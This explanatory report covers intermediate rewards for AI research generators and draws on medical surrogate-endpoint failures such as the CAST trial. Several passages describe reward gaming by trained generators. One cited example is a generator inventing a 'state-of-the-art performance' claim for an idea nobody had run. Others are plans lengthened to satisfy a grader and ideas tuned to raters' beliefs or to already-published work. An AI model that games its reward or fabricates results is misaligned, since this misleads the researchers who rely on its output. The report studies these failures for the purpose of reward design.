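# Designing Intermediate Rewards for AI Research Generators: Lessons from Surrogate Endpoints

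## Why would an AI research generator need intermediate rewards?

A research generator is an AI system that proposes hypotheses, research ideas or experiments, and may also run them. Developers often train such systems by reinforcement learning, which scores each idea the system produces and makes ideas like the high-scoring ones more likely. Ideally the score would be the final outcome, the result people want from the research, such as a replicated finding or a benefit to patients. In most fields that result arrives months or years after the idea, if it arrives at all. Developers therefore measure a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the final outcome because it is faster or cheaper to obtain, and use it as an intermediate reward, a score for training or selection that is available before anyone knows the final outcome. Clinical trials have made the same substitution for decades, often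 measuring a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure, in place of how patients feel, function or survive.

### Research generators and how training changes them

Google DeepMind's Co-Scientist is one example. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* describes several AI agents, built on the Gemini language model, that write, criticize and refine hypotheses in a kind of tournament. Co-Scientist's proposals included existing drugs that might work against acute myeloid leukaemia, and laboratory experiments outside the body supported some of them. Nature Asia described it alongside Robin, a FutureHouse system that also proposes experiments and interprets the results. Other generators have their experiments run automatically. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write ideas for training language models better,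 and an automated system coded each idea and ran it on a cluster of GPUs, the processors that do most AI training.

Reinforcement learning changes the generator itself. *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (Yang, Sarwar and colleagues, 2026) describes a common version, in which the model makes *n* attempts at the same research question and attempt *i* receives a score *r<sub>i</sub>*. The algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each score, giving *A<sub>i</sub>* = *r<sub>i</sub>* − mean(*r*). It then adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts with a positive *A<sub>i</sub>* more probable and attempts with a negative *A<sub>i</sub>* less probable. If four ideas score 6, 2, 0 and 0, the average is 2, so the update pushes the model towards the first idea and away from the last two, and gives the second no push. After many rounds, the model proposes different ideas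 than it did at the start, and the scores have determined which ones.

### Why final outcomes make poor rewards

This difficulty hardly arises in mathematics, because a computer can check a formal proof as soon as the generator has written it. The generator can therefore train directly on whether the proof is correct. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) link quick checking in mathematics and program search to the success of methods that generate and score many candidates, some of which have improved bounds on problems that had been open for decades. In biomedicine, by contrast, they write that AI systems must learn from "sparse, delayed, and noisy feedback", because each test is slow and expensive and gives researchers only part of the information they want.

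Existing systems reflect this difference. Only nine of the systems in the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) close the whole loop from idea to result and back, and seven of those use a check that a machine can carry out. Only one of the nine, a materials-science system called CAMEO that predates language-model agents, closed its loop with outside validation by physical experiment.

The obvious reasons are delay and cost. *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) notes that in the design of biological molecules, someone has to synthesize and test each candidate, and both steps remain slow and expensive. AI research faces a similar problem, even though its experiments are only computation. Yang and colleagues point out that a server can generate many ideas at once and share computation among them, whereas every experiment needs its own isolated environment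 and machine time. The resources needed for experiments therefore grow in direct proportion to their number. In *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), scoring one batch of ideas occupied 256 GPUs in one setting and 1,024 in another.

Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, calculated the cost of a full reinforcement learning run. Testing one proposal on a very small model, with 486 million parameters, takes about 45 GPU-hours. A run with 100 updates, 32 research situations per update and 8 proposals per situation needs 25,600 such tests, or 1,152,000 GPU-hours, at a cost of more than $16 million. According to König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, developers of the largest models make design decisions at a scale where they can train the model only once, so they cannot test thousands of alternatives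 at that scale.

Money would not fix the other two defects, noise and missing results. Replication in the social sciences shows both. SCORE, a program of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, began in 2019 and grew to 865 researchers (The New York Times, 2026). *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), which presents the program's main replication results, reports that the teams started replications of 198 of 1,500 eligible papers and finished 164. Which papers they replicated depended on feasibility, resources and the availability of interested researchers. Psychology accounted for 24.6% of the eligible papers but 35.4% of the completed replications. A generator trained on these outcomes would learn mostly about claims that are convenient to replicate.

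The completed replications do not give an unambiguous score either. By the usual criterion, which requires a statistically significant result in the same pattern as the original, 49.3% of the papers replicated. The rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen proposed criteria, although not every criterion suited every paper. If these results were turned into a reward, the choice of criterion would determine the score of many of the ideas.

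Automated experiments are also noisy, because the score depends on both the quality of an idea and the quality of its execution. Si and colleagues had two models write the code for ideas from Claude-4.5-Sonnet. In one of their two research settings, 84% of the ideas ran successfully when Claude-4.5-Sonnet wrote the code and 42% when GPT-5 did. In *Continually self-improving AI*, a failed run scores zero, so the score can't distinguish a good idea with a bug in its code from a worthless one.

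### What may count as a final outcome

Before choosing a proxy, a designer has to decide what it is a proxy for. Most scientists would first say truth, but outside mathematics nobody observes truth directly. Replication is the nearest observable thing, and it is imperfect. A true finding can fail to replicate because the second study missed the effect or differed from the first in some detail that mattered, and a false finding can replicate by luck.

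A finding can replicate and still have too small an effect to be of practical use. The median effect in the SCORE replications was a correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies. A correlation of 0.10 corresponds to about 1% of the variation in the measured outcome. Conversely, a training trick may improve a model even if its inventor's explanation is wrong.

Another outcome is uptake, meaning whether other people cite or use the work. It is the easiest outcome to count but probably the worst to train on. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, studied 228 psychology papers that had failed to replicate. They estimated that a published replication failure was associated with an average citation decline of only 14% over the 14 years after the original publication. A generator rewarded for citations would therefore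 keep most of its reward for a finding that later failed to replicate.

So these outcomes can conflict, and we can't decide which to prefer by measuring them. The same quantity can also be an outcome for one purpose and a proxy for another. Laboratory tests of Co-Scientist's leukaemia candidates may be the result a cell biologist is interested in, but they are only an early signal for a patient. Moskowitz points out in *The Immortal Killifish Problem*, an essay on objectives for scientific AI, that every translation of a broad purpose into something measurable relies on the hypothesis that progress on the measure will advance the purpose, which can be false.

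### A hypothetical example: one-hour runs and full-scale runs

Suppose a generator proposes changes to how a company trains its language models. For each proposal, the company trains two small models for one hour, one with the change and one without, and uses the difference in their performance as the intermediate reward. The final outcome is the gain from the same change in a full-scale training run, which the company learns months later.

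Rewarding the generator on the results of short runs would greatly reduce the time it spends waiting for feedback. Suppose it needs 100 updates in sequence, and the company can test all the proposals in an update at the same time. With one-hour runs, the waiting adds up to just over four days. If each full-scale result took three months, it would add up to 25 years.

König and colleagues have a notation that makes the gamble precise. Write ψ for the full-scale training recipe, *a* for the proposed change and *y* for performance. The effect of the change is

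τ(*a*, *y*; ψ) = E[*y*(*a*) | ψ] − E[*y*(∅) | ψ],

the expected performance with the change minus the expected performance without it. The one-hour run estimates the same effect under a scaled-down recipe ψ′. Nothing guarantees that the two effects agree. They do not need to agree exactly, though. The algorithm subtracts the group average, so if small runs overstated every gain by the same amount, the error would cancel and the generator would learn the same lesson. The harm comes from errors that differ between ideas, above all when the small run favours a kind of change that stops helping at full scale.

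Both possibilities are realistic. König and colleagues cite a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the computing power. They also cite several reports of predictions that held only while the mix of training data stayed the same. Researchers can't tell which case applies from small runs alone and have to run further experiments at larger scale. The example is also close to current practice, since Si and colleagues scored ideas on 25-minute training runs and called the score a "proxy reward".

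### The correspondence with surrogate endpoints

The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group's *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from two US health agencies, defines a surrogate endpoint as one that trials use as a substitute for directly measuring how a patient feels, functions or survives. A surrogate is useful because it predicts a benefit to the patient, and it need not be a benefit in itself.

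Blood pressure is the standard example of a successful surrogate endpoint. Ellenberg (1993) explained in *Surrogate endpoints* that lowering a patient's blood pressure has no effect the patient can feel, but trials had amply shown that it reduces heart attacks and strokes. Makers of new blood-pressure drugs therefore needed to show only that the drugs lowered blood pressure.

| | Medicine | Research generator |
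|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Treatment (a new blood-pressure drug) | Idea (a change to how a model trains) |
| Early measure | Surrogate endpoint (blood pressure) | Intermediate reward (gain in a one-hour run) |
| Result that matters | Clinical outcome (heart attack, stroke) | Final outcome (gain in a full-scale run) |

Ellenberg gave other reasons besides speed for using surrogates. They can be cheaper or less invasive to measure, and sometimes they give a more precise answer than the clinical outcome does. If many patients in a cancer trial die of other causes or receive further treatments later, their survival times are a less precise measure of the effect of the drug under test. A full-scale training run that combines dozens of changes has a similar weakness, because it is hard to tell from the result what any one change did. An intermediate reward can therefore sometimes be more informative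 about a change than the final outcome is.

US regulators also grade surrogates by the evidence behind them. A validated surrogate has a clear mechanism and strong clinical data showing that effects on it predict a specific benefit. A "reasonably likely" surrogate has a strong rationale but not enough data, and drugs approved on that basis have had to undergo confirmatory trials afterwards. A candidate surrogate is still under evaluation. The one-hour run would start as a candidate, however sensible it looked. Plausible surrogates have misled doctors before. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, for example, drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats increased deaths.

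The correspondence breaks down at one important point. A drug is the same molecule at the end of its trial as at the beginning, whatever the blood-pressure readings show. An intermediate reward alters the generator, and the altered generator produces different ideas, including kinds of idea on which nobody has ever compared the proxy with the final outcome. (Drug companies do also choose which molecules to develop by looking at surrogates, but that adjustment takes years and passes through many human decisions.)

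To avoid the $16 million bill, Lin and colleagues had a language model predict the gain from each proposal, using the records of 100 real experiments, and trained the generator on the predictions. When those records stayed fixed, the predictor's accuracy at picking the better of two proposals fell from 72% to 37% during training, below the 50% expected from chance. For example, the predictor forecast that a certain optimizer change would improve NanoChat, a small language model, but a real run showed that it made the model worse. Because the generator was trained on this mistaken prediction, the share of its NanoChat proposals that made the change rose from 30% to 79% by step 64.

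### Five design proposals

Five proposals aim to keep an intermediate reward tied to the final outcome. Designers can validate the proxy separately for each hypothesis class, a group of hypotheses for which they expect the proxy to relate to the final outcome in the same way. They can keep some final outcomes out of training and selection, as an audit holdout for checking whether the proxy still works. They can penalize off-pathway effects, the effects on the final outcome that do not pass through the proxy. For example, a training change might improve the one-hour score but make full-scale runs unstable. They can limit optimization pressure, which is how strongly the system selects or trains for high proxy scores. Finally, they can apply delayed reward correction, revising the reward, or the model that produces it, once final outcomes arrive.

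## Which early signals are used as rewards today, and how well do they predict results?

All five proposals start from a proxy that a developer has already chosen, and today's proxies vary widely in how close they are to the final outcome. The most distant is judged promise, a person's or a model's opinion of how good an untested idea is. Predicted uptake is closer, in which a model trained on the citation counts of past papers forecasts how much other researchers would use the idea. The closest proxies are the measured results of small experiments on the idea itself, such as the one-hour training runs in the earlier example.

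| Signal | How it becomes a number | What nobody has observed |
|---|---|---|
| Judged promise | Share of rubric items satisfied, share of wins against other ideas, or a score learned from experts' preferences | Whether the idea works |
| Predicted uptake | Predicted level of citations, or share of wins in predicted citations | Whether the idea works, and whether anyone would cite it |
| Measured result | Gain over a comparison run without the idea | Whether the gain holds at full scale, in patients or in a replication |

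This order ranks the signals by how close they are to the final result, and closer signals are not necessarily more accurate. An experienced scientist may foresee a problem that a badly chosen small experiment would miss. But only an experiment can reveal something about the idea that nobody knew when it was written down.

### Rubrics and checklists

Breaking an opinion into yes-or-no questions can turn it into a number. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to write research plans without running any of them. Another model extracted a research goal and a rubric (a list of requirements for a good plan) from each of thousands of published papers. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models consult when they use software tools. Its rubric required the method to run without human help and to determine when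 to stop revising.

The generator saw only the goal. A frozen copy of the original model acted as the grader. It saw the ten rubric items and also checked the plan for general faults such as vagueness, overlooked flaws and needless cost. An item counted as satisfied only if the grader found no fault in the relevant part of the plan. The reward was

reward = (satisfied items ÷ all items) − format penalty.

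A plan that satisfied seven of ten items scored 0.7, and a plan longer than 750 words lost one point. The word limit was necessary because plans grew much longer in early experiments. A longer plan is more likely to address every item, and language models used as judges also tend to give longer answers higher scores.

Goel and colleagues then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans from before and after training, for 100 research goals. The experts preferred the trained model's plans in 70.0% of comparisons and expected them to lead to better research outcomes in 73.4%. They preferred them on feasibility in only 36.4%. Training had made the plans more thorough but more complicated. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so even the figure for expected outcomes reflects only the experts' judgment.

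The grader seems to have caused the complexity. During training, its scores for how economical the plans were rose steadily, while those from a stronger model, Claude-4-Sonnet, fell. The two graders' overall scores also diverged after about 120 training steps, so Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100.

*EvoIdeator* (2026) describes a similar reward with a fixed checklist of nine items. Five are primary: whether the idea builds on established work, is feasible, states a specific problem, plans for risks and includes a method that could refute it. The other four are layout, writing, innovation and length. If an idea passes at least four primary items, its reward is the number of primary items it passes. Otherwise, its reward is the total number of items it passes.

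The rule is supposed to put scientific substance before presentation, but as printed it can do the opposite. An idea that passes three primary items and all four others earns a reward of 7. If the generator revises the idea so that it passes a fourth primary item, the reward drops to 4. The reward would discourage this improvement even if every yes-or-no judgment were correct.

Other systems use tournaments or debates between ideas instead of a checklist, and score each idea by its win rate. But a generator can learn to win debates without producing better ideas.

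### Do model judges agree with experts?

Rewards of this kind usually rely on a language model to judge ideas, because experts are too slow and expensive to score every idea during training. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) made the largest comparison of such judges with scientists in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*. They took the central puzzle from each of 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, and had 26 language models propose hypotheses about it. They then invited the scientists who wrote the preprints to rate five of these hypotheses for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to pursue them. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 gave usable ratings.

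When three language models rated the hypotheses on the same scales, none of their ratings had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' ratings on any dimension. A correlation of 0.35 accounts for about 12% of the variation in the ratings. The models placed almost everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the scientists rated weak ideas harshly. The models also favoured AI-written hypotheses. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, gave them an average novelty rating of 6.67 out of 9, compared with 4.36 for the authors' own hypotheses.

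A reward can still work when the judge's scores are compressed, because the training algorithm uses only the differences between scores within a group of ideas. But the judge must rank those ideas correctly. When Bao and colleagues asked language models to choose the better of two hypotheses, the models' choices matched the scientists' on 53% to 61% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' choices also changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

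*SoundnessBench* (2026) reports an extreme example of a lenient judge. With a standard prompt, LLaMA-3.3-70B correctly classified every proposal that experts considered sound but only 5.4% of those they considered unsound. With a harsher prompt, it correctly classified 55.6% of the unsound proposals but only 74.4% of the sound ones.

Developers can improve on this by training a reward model, a model that learns to predict a score and then supplies the reward for another model. Bao and colleagues trained one on the scientists' ratings with a standard method, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each idea *A* a score *s<sub>A</sub>* and assumes that

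P(expert prefers *A* to *B*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(*s<sub>A</sub>* − *s<sub>B</sub>*)</sup>).

If two ideas have equal scores, the predicted chance that an expert chooses *A* is 50%, and if *A* scores one point higher, it is 73%. Training adjusts the scores to make the experts' actual choices as probable as possible. On new pairs of biology ideas, the trained model's choices matched the scientists' 69% of the time on novelty, 67% on probability and 62% on feasibility.

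Those figures look modest until one sees how often experts agree with each other. Bao and colleagues calculated that independent reviewers of the same conference submissions agreed on which of two was better 61.0% of the time. (The comparison is loose, since the reviewers were judging whole papers and the survey respondents were judging hypotheses about their own work.)

A more serious problem is that the reward model may have learned to predict whether a hypothesis matches what its raters already believe, so a generator could raise its reward by proposing such hypotheses. Scientists in the survey rated hypotheses that resembled their own as more feasible and more likely to be true, and were more willing to pursue them. Nobody tested the hypotheses, so we don't know whether the ones that resembled the scientists' own would also have held up better.

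Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, put more effort into obtaining reliable expert labels. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write proposals for AI safety research and asked experienced safety researchers to score them. Four researchers scored each group of proposals separately, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Estimated agreement between researchers was only 53% before the discussions. Afterward, among judgments made with strong confidence, it was 68%. Baig, Joren and Benton then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points on a five-point scale, which left 92 pairs with an estimated human agreement of 77%.

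The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the experts on 60% of these pairs, plus or minus about ten percentage points. Two other leading models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, performed near chance. Almost all the models tested scored within two standard deviations of chance.

With only 92 pairs, differences between models mean little, but the overall result is hard to dismiss. Models that can do days of skilled programming work are barely better than chance at picking the proposal that safety researchers prefer. More encouragingly, Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answer the same question, models pay too much attention to how directly each one answers it. But group-based training needs same-question comparisons, because the generator makes several attempts at one question.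 The 92 pairs were also chosen to be clear cases, and most pairs in a training run would be closer in quality.

### Rewards from citations

Citations have one advantage over judged promise, since they record what researchers did with an idea after publication. But they take years to accumulate, so developers train a reward model on old papers and use its predictions for new ideas. *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact* (Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) did this in computer science.

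They started from papers published between 2010 and 2024 and divided each paper's citation count *c* by its age in years *a*. The result, *x* = *c* ÷ *a*, determined which of five bins the paper fell into:

| Bin | Citations per year | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | Up to about 0.32 | 0 |
| Low | Up to 5 | 1.25 |
| Medium | 5 to 15 | 2.5 |
| High | 15 to 40 | 3.75 |
| Very high | 40 or more | 5 |

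A five-year-old paper with 60 citations, for example, averages 12 a year and falls into the medium bin. The researchers drew a sample of about 100,000 papers with roughly equal numbers in each bin. A language model reduced each paper to a research goal and a description of the idea, leaving out the results. The researchers trained the reward model on half the sample and the generator on the other half, so that the generator would not train on papers the reward model had memorized.

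The reward model, built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-8B, learned to predict the bin from the goal and the idea. It predicted the correct bin for 48.0% of the test papers, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 without special training and about 20% for guessing, and 90.6% of its predictions were within one bin of the correct one. But the test papers came from the same years as the training papers, so the test shows that the model can place an idea among others from the same period, which is easier than forecasting how new work will be received.

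The generator first learned to imitate the idea descriptions in its half of the papers, then trained with reinforcement learning. For each research goal, it wrote four ideas, and the reward model assigned each idea to a bin, which determined its reward as shown in the table. The algorithm subtracted the group's average from each reward, as in the earlier example, and divided the result by the group's standard deviation. If all four ideas landed in the same bin, their rewards all equaled the average, so the generator learned nothing from them.

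To evaluate the generator, Kale and colleagues gave three language models 7,472 research goals, each with the idea from the original paper and a generated idea. Each model classified the generated idea as impactful or not relative to the original. A majority of the three classified 30.66% of the generated ideas as impactful before the generator had any training, 26.61% after imitation and 51.66% after reinforcement learning.

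| Judge | Before training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 32.66% | 50.58% |
| GPT-4.1 | 52.60% | 81.80% |
| GPT-5.1 | 3.45% | 19.90% |
| Majority vote | 30.66% | 51.66% |

All three judges preferred the trained model, so reinforcement learning clearly shifted its ideas toward those that language models prefer. But the judges disagreed greatly about how many of the ideas were impactful, and the newest judge rejected about 80% of the trained model's ideas. Nobody tested or published the ideas, so the evaluation included no final outcomes such as citations.

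One of the published examples shows how a generator might score well with such judges. The research goal was to detect attempts to fool face recognition software. The trained model's idea included several named components and stated that the method "achieve[s] state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets". No one had run the method, so the result was invented. The accompanying commentary praised the idea for being concrete and technically detailed. The ideas from the other two versions of the model made no such claim. One example can't show how common this is, but a reward model trained on descriptions of published papers could easily learn to give higher scores to ideas that sound like finished work.

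Slightly earlier, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) had also used citations in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, but they compared papers in pairs instead of sorting them into bins. They assembled about 720,000 pairs of papers from the same field and period, with one paper cited far more than the other. They trained a reward model, Scientific Judge, to pick the more cited paper from the titles and abstracts. The best version was right on 82.7% of test pairs, and on 83.1% of pairs from 2025, after its training data ended. The 2025 result is stronger evidence of forecasting than Kale and colleagues have.

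To train the generator, Tong and colleagues had it write a group of *G* follow-up ideas for a given paper, and Scientific Judge compared every idea with every other. Each idea's reward was its share of wins:

*r<sub>i</sub>* = (number of ideas that idea *i* beats) ÷ (*G* − 1).

An idea that beat three of the other four ideas in its group scored 0.75. A panel of three language models preferred ideas from the trained version of the larger generator to those from the untrained version in 81.5% of cases.

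As a control, Tong and colleagues also trained the same generator with a judge that had never learned from citations. The panel still preferred its ideas to the untrained version's in 73.0% of cases, and learning from citations added another 8.5 percentage points. Most of the improvement over an even split therefore appeared without any citation data, so much of what the panel rewarded may have been a general style that language models prefer.

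### Does a citation judge recognize good ideas?

*IDEAREWARD* (Xin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested Scientific Judge and 22 other evaluators on a new benchmark of paired papers, each reduced to a short proposal with a title, question, motivation, method and experiment plan. Some pairs had one accepted and one rejected conference paper. In others, the papers covered very similar topics, but one had collected citations at least twice as fast.

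Scientific Judge did much worse here than in its developers' tests. It was right on 60.6% of the citation pairs and only 51.6% of the review pairs, although Tong and colleagues reported 88.5% on pairs with different review scores. When human experts compared human-written ideas with AI-written ones, Scientific Judge's choices matched theirs just 20% of the time.

Several differences between the tests could explain the drop, but the most likely is that abstracts usually report results and proposals have none to report. Kale and colleagues had suspected that a judge trained on abstracts would rely on how results are phrased and how popular the topic is. A generator's ideas also have no results, so the benchmark based on proposals is closer to what a reward model has to judge.

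Xin and colleagues then trained a reward model, IdeaReward, on 19,670 pairs drawn from peer reviews, citations and artificially constructed comparisons. It reached 67.8% on the review pairs and 72.4% on the citation pairs, while the best of the other evaluators reached 62.8% and 60.6%. Combining signals evidently helps, and it also makes it harder for a generator to exploit the quirks of any one signal. However, Xin and colleagues used the model to select ideas and did not report training a generator with it.

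In a selection test, IdeaReward and several other models each chose the best of seven ideas on each of 60 topics. Two experts preferred IdeaReward's choice to GPT-5.5's in 63.3% of the comparisons that were not ties, but the difference was not statistically significant. Like the models, the experts were judging proposals that nobody had carried out.

The usefulness of a reward model depends more on the pattern of its errors than on its accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time can still be useful if its errors are random, because they tend to cancel over thousands of comparisons and the generator gradually improves. But if the errors always favour the same kind of idea, the generator learns to favour it too.

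Xin and colleagues tested judgments of novelty by giving four evaluators 50 ideas from papers that were already public. A good evaluator should have recognized the ideas as old, but each evaluator called between 42% and 100% of them novel. Intern-Atlas called all 50 novel, even though it had found the original paper for 80% of them. A generator trained on these judgments could earn a reward for proposing published work.

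### What happened when researchers carried out the ideas

Only one of these studies compared how promising ideas were judged to be with how they turned out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them an idea about language models. Human experts had written 19 of the ideas, and an AI system based on Claude-3.5-Sonnet had written the other 24. The researchers did not know whether their idea came from a human or the AI. They spent an average of 103 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper on the results. They could change details such as datasets, but not the proposed method.

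Expert reviewers scored the ideas from 1 to 10 before anyone tried them. Then 58 reviewers, who also did not know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects.

| Average score | AI ideas: before → after | Change | Human ideas: before → after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 → 4.73 | −1.05 | 4.91 → 4.90 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | 5.65 → 3.90 | −1.76 | 4.40 → 4.48 | +0.08 |
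| Effectiveness | 6.00 → 4.13 | −1.88 | 4.83 → 4.78 | −0.05 |
| Overall | 5.38 → 3.41 | −1.98 | 4.60 → 3.97 | −0.63 |

The AI ideas clearly led on every measure before execution but finished slightly behind afterwards, although the final difference was not statistically significant when each idea counted once. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the comparison ideas on all four measures.

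The reviewers' comments suggest why. Before execution, many reviewers assumed the method would work and asked how exciting it would be if it did. Afterwards they had results, and they also noticed missing comparisons, high computing costs and poorly chosen metrics. Reviewers had given some AI ideas credit for ambitious plans that proved impractical. One idea about cultural differences had impressed them because native speakers would evaluate the output, but the researcher who carried it out had to use a language model instead. Six AI ideas lost a human evaluation in this way, though leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

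For reward design, the drop in scores matters less than whether the ideas with higher early scores also did better after execution. If every AI idea lost the same two points, the error would cancel in training, as would a uniform overstatement by small runs. But there is little sign that the higher-scored ideas did better. Among the AI ideas, the correlation between scores before and after execution was −0.09 for the overall score, 0.17 for effectiveness and −0.32 for excitement. Among the human ideas, the correlation for the overall score was only slightly higher, at 0.16.

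These correlations are imprecise. With only 24 AI ideas, the data are compatible with a true correlation of about 0.3 for the overall score, and having few reviewers per idea adds noise to both scores. The study also covered only new ways of prompting language models, and the AI ideas came from a model that is now old. Its endpoint was still expert opinion, although the experts were judging completed experiments. The study is nevertheless the most direct evidence available on whether judged promise predicts results, and it does not support using expert scores of untested ideas as a reward.

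### Measured results of small experiments

Si, Hashimoto and Yang suggested training reward models on the outcomes of past experiments, so that the models learn which ideas worked and not merely which ones impressed people. They also suggested using experimental results directly as the reward. Human researchers can't supply those results at the necessary scale, because the 43 projects in their study took more than 4,000 hours, and the reinforcement learning run that Lin and colleagues priced would have needed 25,600 tests.

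Developers who want measured results therefore use automated experiments small enough to repeat thousands of times. The reward is simple to compute. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, it was the performance a model reached with the proposed change in a 25-minute training run. Such a reward doesn't favor ideas that merely sound good, but training on execution results has other problems.

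It is still unclear whether success in the small setting carries over to the large one. Some of the cases that König and colleagues collected suggest it does, and others suggest it doesn't.

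## Why did plausible surrogate endpoints in medicine fail?

To find out whether improving an early result also improves the final one, researchers have to measure both for the same interventions. Medical researchers have done this in many large trials and found that improving several plausible surrogate endpoints did not improve the final outcome. In the worst cases, treatments that improved the surrogate killed patients.

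### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

People who have had a heart attack often have premature beats, extra contractions that begin in the heart's main pumping chambers. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that people with these irregular beats have almost four times the usual risk of death from heart problems. Damaged heart tissue also produces stray electrical activity, which might plausibly set off a lethal rhythm. Three drugs, encainide, flecainide and moricizine, suppressed the beats well, so it seemed they would prevent deaths.

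Doctors acted on this argument before anyone had tested it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved encainide and flecainide for life-threatening arrhythmias and for some less severe arrhythmias that caused symptoms, but doctors also prescribed them to suppress abnormal heartbeats that seemed harmless. In April 1989, manufacturers estimated that more than 200,000 people in the United States were taking one of the two drugs (Maloney, 1989, *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*).

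The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, tested whether suppressing premature heartbeats saved lives. The researchers recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six premature beats an hour and few or no symptoms from them. Each patient first took the drugs in an open-label phase, and only those whose premature beats were sufficiently suppressed were randomly assigned to an active drug or a placebo. 2 Minute Medicine's *The CAST trial* puts the required suppression at 80–90%. By March 30, 1989, 2,309 patients had started the open-label phase and 1,727 (75%) had responded, according to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989).

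Selecting patients this way tested the surrogate under the most favorable conditions. Everyone in the drug groups had already shown the desired response, so a failure to suppress the beats could not explain a bad result.

After an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died, compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo. An independent safety board reviewed these figures in April 1989, and the investigators stopped both drugs. NEJM Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991) gives the final totals as 63 deaths among 755 patients on the drugs and 26 among 743 on placebo, a difference of nearly five deaths per 100 patients.

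| Cause of death | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| All causes | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were supposed to prevent. The two groups had similar rates of fainting, heart failure, repeat heart attacks and other nonlethal events, so doctors who had watched for those as well as for premature beats would still have missed the danger.

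The researchers kept testing moricizine, which had shown no clear harm by 1989, but they stopped that trial early too. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 patients who did not take it.

In 1991 nobody knew how encainide and flecainide had killed people. Later evidence suggests that the drugs become dangerous when part of the heart muscle loses its blood supply. *Narrow therapeutic index drugs*, a review of flecainide's pharmacology, describes experiments in which ordinary treatment concentrations caused lethal rhythms in dogs during an acute loss of blood supply. In dogs whose heart attacks had healed, dangerous rhythms required concentrations about 20 times higher. The CAST patients fit this pattern. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports that the drugs multiplied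 the risk of death by 8.7 in patients with non-Q-wave heart attacks and by 1.7 in patients with Q-wave heart attacks, and suggests that blood supply therefore matters more than scarring.

If this explanation is right, the drugs could suppress stray beats on an ordinary day and still provoke a fatal rhythm during the patient's next heart attack. A heart recording made before then would show only the improvement.

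Moskowitz applies the case to scientific AI and argues that a perfect optimizer could have ranked encainide and flecainide very highly, because they did suppress the beats. A better search would have found more drugs like them.

### Rosiglitazone and fluoride

US regulators approved the diabetes drug rosiglitazone in 1999, and European regulators in 2000, because short trials showed that it lowered two surrogate endpoints, blood glucose and HbA1c (a measure of average blood glucose over the preceding months). About ten years later, pooled trial results and a six-year trial with 4,447 patients showed that adding rosiglitazone to standard treatment did not lower cardiovascular risk and that more patients were hospitalized with heart failure (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022, *Surrogate endpoints in trials*). There may also have been more heart attacks, though the evidence for that was weaker.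 Rosiglitazone did control blood glucose, but measuring glucose could not detect the drug's other effects on the heart.

Bone density is a reasonable guide to strength in ordinary bone, but it was a poor guide in women treated with sodium fluoride. Women lose bone after menopause and break bones more easily, and fluoride stimulates bone formation. Fleming and DeMets describe a four-year trial in 202 women with osteoporosis, in which fluoride increased the density of the lower spine by 35%. Yet the women on fluoride had 72 fractures outside the spine, compared with 24 in the placebo group, and somewhat more new spinal fractures (163 compared with 136). The trial's researchers concluded that fluoride had made the bones denser but also more brittle.

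### Four causal structures behind the failures

Each of these surrogates was correlated with the outcome, meaning that people with better readings tend to do better. But "a correlate does not a surrogate make," as Fleming and DeMets put it. The harder requirement for a surrogate is that a treatment's effect on the reading predicts its effect on the person. Fleming and DeMets described four causal structures in which the correlation holds but the prediction fails. The table gives a counterpart of each for the company that tests training changes in one-hour runs.

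| Causal structure | Likely error | Counterpart in one-hour runs |
|---|---|---|
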